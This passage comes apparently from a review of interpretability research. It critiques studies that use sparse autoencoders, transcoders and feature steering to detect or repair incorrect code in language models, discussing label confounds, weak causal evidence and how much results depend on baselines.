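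Even within one language, the classifier is far too inaccurate to replace tests. When set to catch 95% of the incorrect Python lines, it also flags 78% of the correct ones. The comparison with the baselines is also uneven, because CodeCircuit learned from labelled examples and the baselines, which measure properties such as confidence, did not. Comparing CodeCircuit with an ordinary probe trained on the same labels, but with the hidden states as input, would show whether the graph adds anything.

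The labels are another problem. GPT-4o assigned them by reading the code, and the researchers did not run any tests. They also told GPT-4o to mark every line after the first violation of the task as wrong, even lines that were fine, so later lines are more likely to be labelled wrong. Later lines also follow more text, which probably makes their graphs larger. A classifier could therefore do fairly well by inferring a line's position from the size of its graph. This might also explain why AUROC rose from about 80 to nearly 92 for longer programs, which the researchers attribute to richer internal activity. A simple check would be to predict the labels from line number alone.

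Their causal evidence comes mainly from one binary search. The model wrote `high = mid`, which can cause an endless loop. When the researchers set one transcoder feature to zero, the model wrote `high = mid - 1` and completed the program correctly. This shows that the feature affected that line, but the repair would look the same whether or not the feature represents a "greedy matching" heuristic, as they interpret it. They do not report how often such edits work or how often they break correct code. The losses in Tahimic and Cheng's study show why the rate of breakage matters.

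### Correctness is not in the text

The function `count_positive` is correct if the task is to count numbers above zero, but the same code is wrong if zero should count too. Correctness is a relation between a program and a task, and tests check that relation on only a few inputs. This makes correctness unusually hard to study with an interpretability method, because many simpler properties correlate with it.

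Problem difficulty is the most obvious alternative explanation in Tahimic and Cheng's study, since a model could detect that a problem is hard before starting on it. Familiarity is another, because models tend to do better on problems that resemble their training data. In Melo and colleagues' pairs, the task stays the same, but the repaired function may also differ from the original in style or length.

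Code makes these explanations easy to separate. A researcher could keep a function unchanged and edit the task so that the function becomes wrong, for example by requiring that zero count as positive. The activation of a feature that represents correctness should then change, while that of a feature that represents the function's style should not. Comparing a right and a wrong program of similar length for the same task would also control for difficulty. The researcher would have to measure the feature after the model had read the program.

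Researchers who study truth in English text face a similar problem. Whether "It is raining" is true depends on the day, and a feature that seems to represent truth may instead respond to confident or familiar wording. Whether a model recognises an entity is easier to study because it concerns what the model itself can recall, which a researcher can test by asking the model about the entity.

### Criticisms of sparse autoencoders in general

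Most of the weaknesses in these studies have counterparts in research on English. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies, and none of its task categories is source code. It distinguishes between several claims that researchers often treat as one. A feature may have a clear meaning, help predict an outcome, or be useful for steering without being part of the computation that normally produces the model's answer.

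They illustrate the last point with a small example in which a hidden state has three numbers and the output is the sum of the second and third. Prompt A gives the state (2, 0, 1) and prompt B gives (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0, and only the third number causes the difference. Copying the part of A's state that lies along the direction (1, 1, 0) into B changes B's state to (1, 1, 0) and its output to 1. The patch reproduces A's output without changing the third number. It does this by using A's first number, which doesn't affect the output, to change B's second number, which was 0 for both prompts. The feature that corrected the binary search could have worked in the same way.

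Lamsiyah and colleagues also show how much results depend on the comparison. In a benchmark for controlling which language a model answers in, simple directions taken from the hidden states scored 84.5, while directions from a sparse autoencoder scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, which may account for part of the gap. In another study, steering improved sentiment classification by 37 points with one prompt and by 3 with another. Tahimic and Cheng used a single prompt format, so their steering results may be just as sensitive to wording.

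The survey recommends starting with a well-tuned supervised probe when the target is known, as it is for correctness, where tests supply the labels. The case for sparse autoencoders is stronger when researchers don't yet know what they are looking for and want a reusable set of features to explore. Their value for steering is also still debated, and *Steering LLMs?* argues that they can outperform simple baselines.

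One of the survey's technical concerns is that replacing a hidden state with the autoencoder's reconstruction deletes everything the autoencoder missed, which alone can damage the output. Tahimic and Cheng steered by adding a direction to the original state, so the programs they broke can't have failed for this reason.

### Whether general features cover code

Tahimic and Cheng, like He and colleagues, used published features for Gemma instead of training their own on code. The published features are meant to cover text in general. Reusing them saves a lot of computation, but an autoencoder has a limited number of features and benefits most from using them for common patterns.

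Even very large autoencoders lack features for some of the information in a model. O'Neill and colleagues mention that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but an autoencoder with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. An autoencoder could also easily miss a subtle programming error, so failing to find a correctness feature is weak evidence that the model does not represent correctness.

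O'Neill and colleagues describe further problems that can affect any domain. One concept may be split among several features, or a specific feature may replace a general one in some cases. For example, a feature for division by zero might activate in place of a general error feature, which would then seem to miss an obvious case. Autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points also learn substantially different features. Feature 5441 in layer 19, which Tahimic and Cheng used to predict failure, might therefore have no exact counterpart after another training run.

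Their medical results suggest that training autoencoders on code would help, but this remains a guess until someone compares general and code-specific autoencoders on the same code model. Published code has usually had its obvious errors removed, so to learn features for mistakes, an autoencoder may need many examples of broken programs and failed attempts.

### Compared with the original methods

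The equations needed no change for code. Tahimic and Cheng replaced knowledge of an entity with test results and used different statistics to choose features for prediction and steering. CodeCircuit replaced reasoning steps with lines of code, a less natural division because a line may be correct only in combination with later ones.

One finding from the entity study did carry over to code. Ferrando and colleagues found directions in a base model that also affected its chat-tuned version. Similarly, Tahimic and Cheng's steering direction repaired 4.04% of failed programs in the base model and 2.93% in the instruction-tuned model. Their claim that the failure feature also remains reliable is weaker, because its F1 in the instruction-tuned model was 0.772, while always predicting failure would give about 0.762.

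The interventions show that some features affect whether a model writes working code, but they have not separated correctness from layout, difficulty or general damage to the model. Separating them would require a feature whose activation changes when the task changes, and an intervention that repairs more programs than it breaks.
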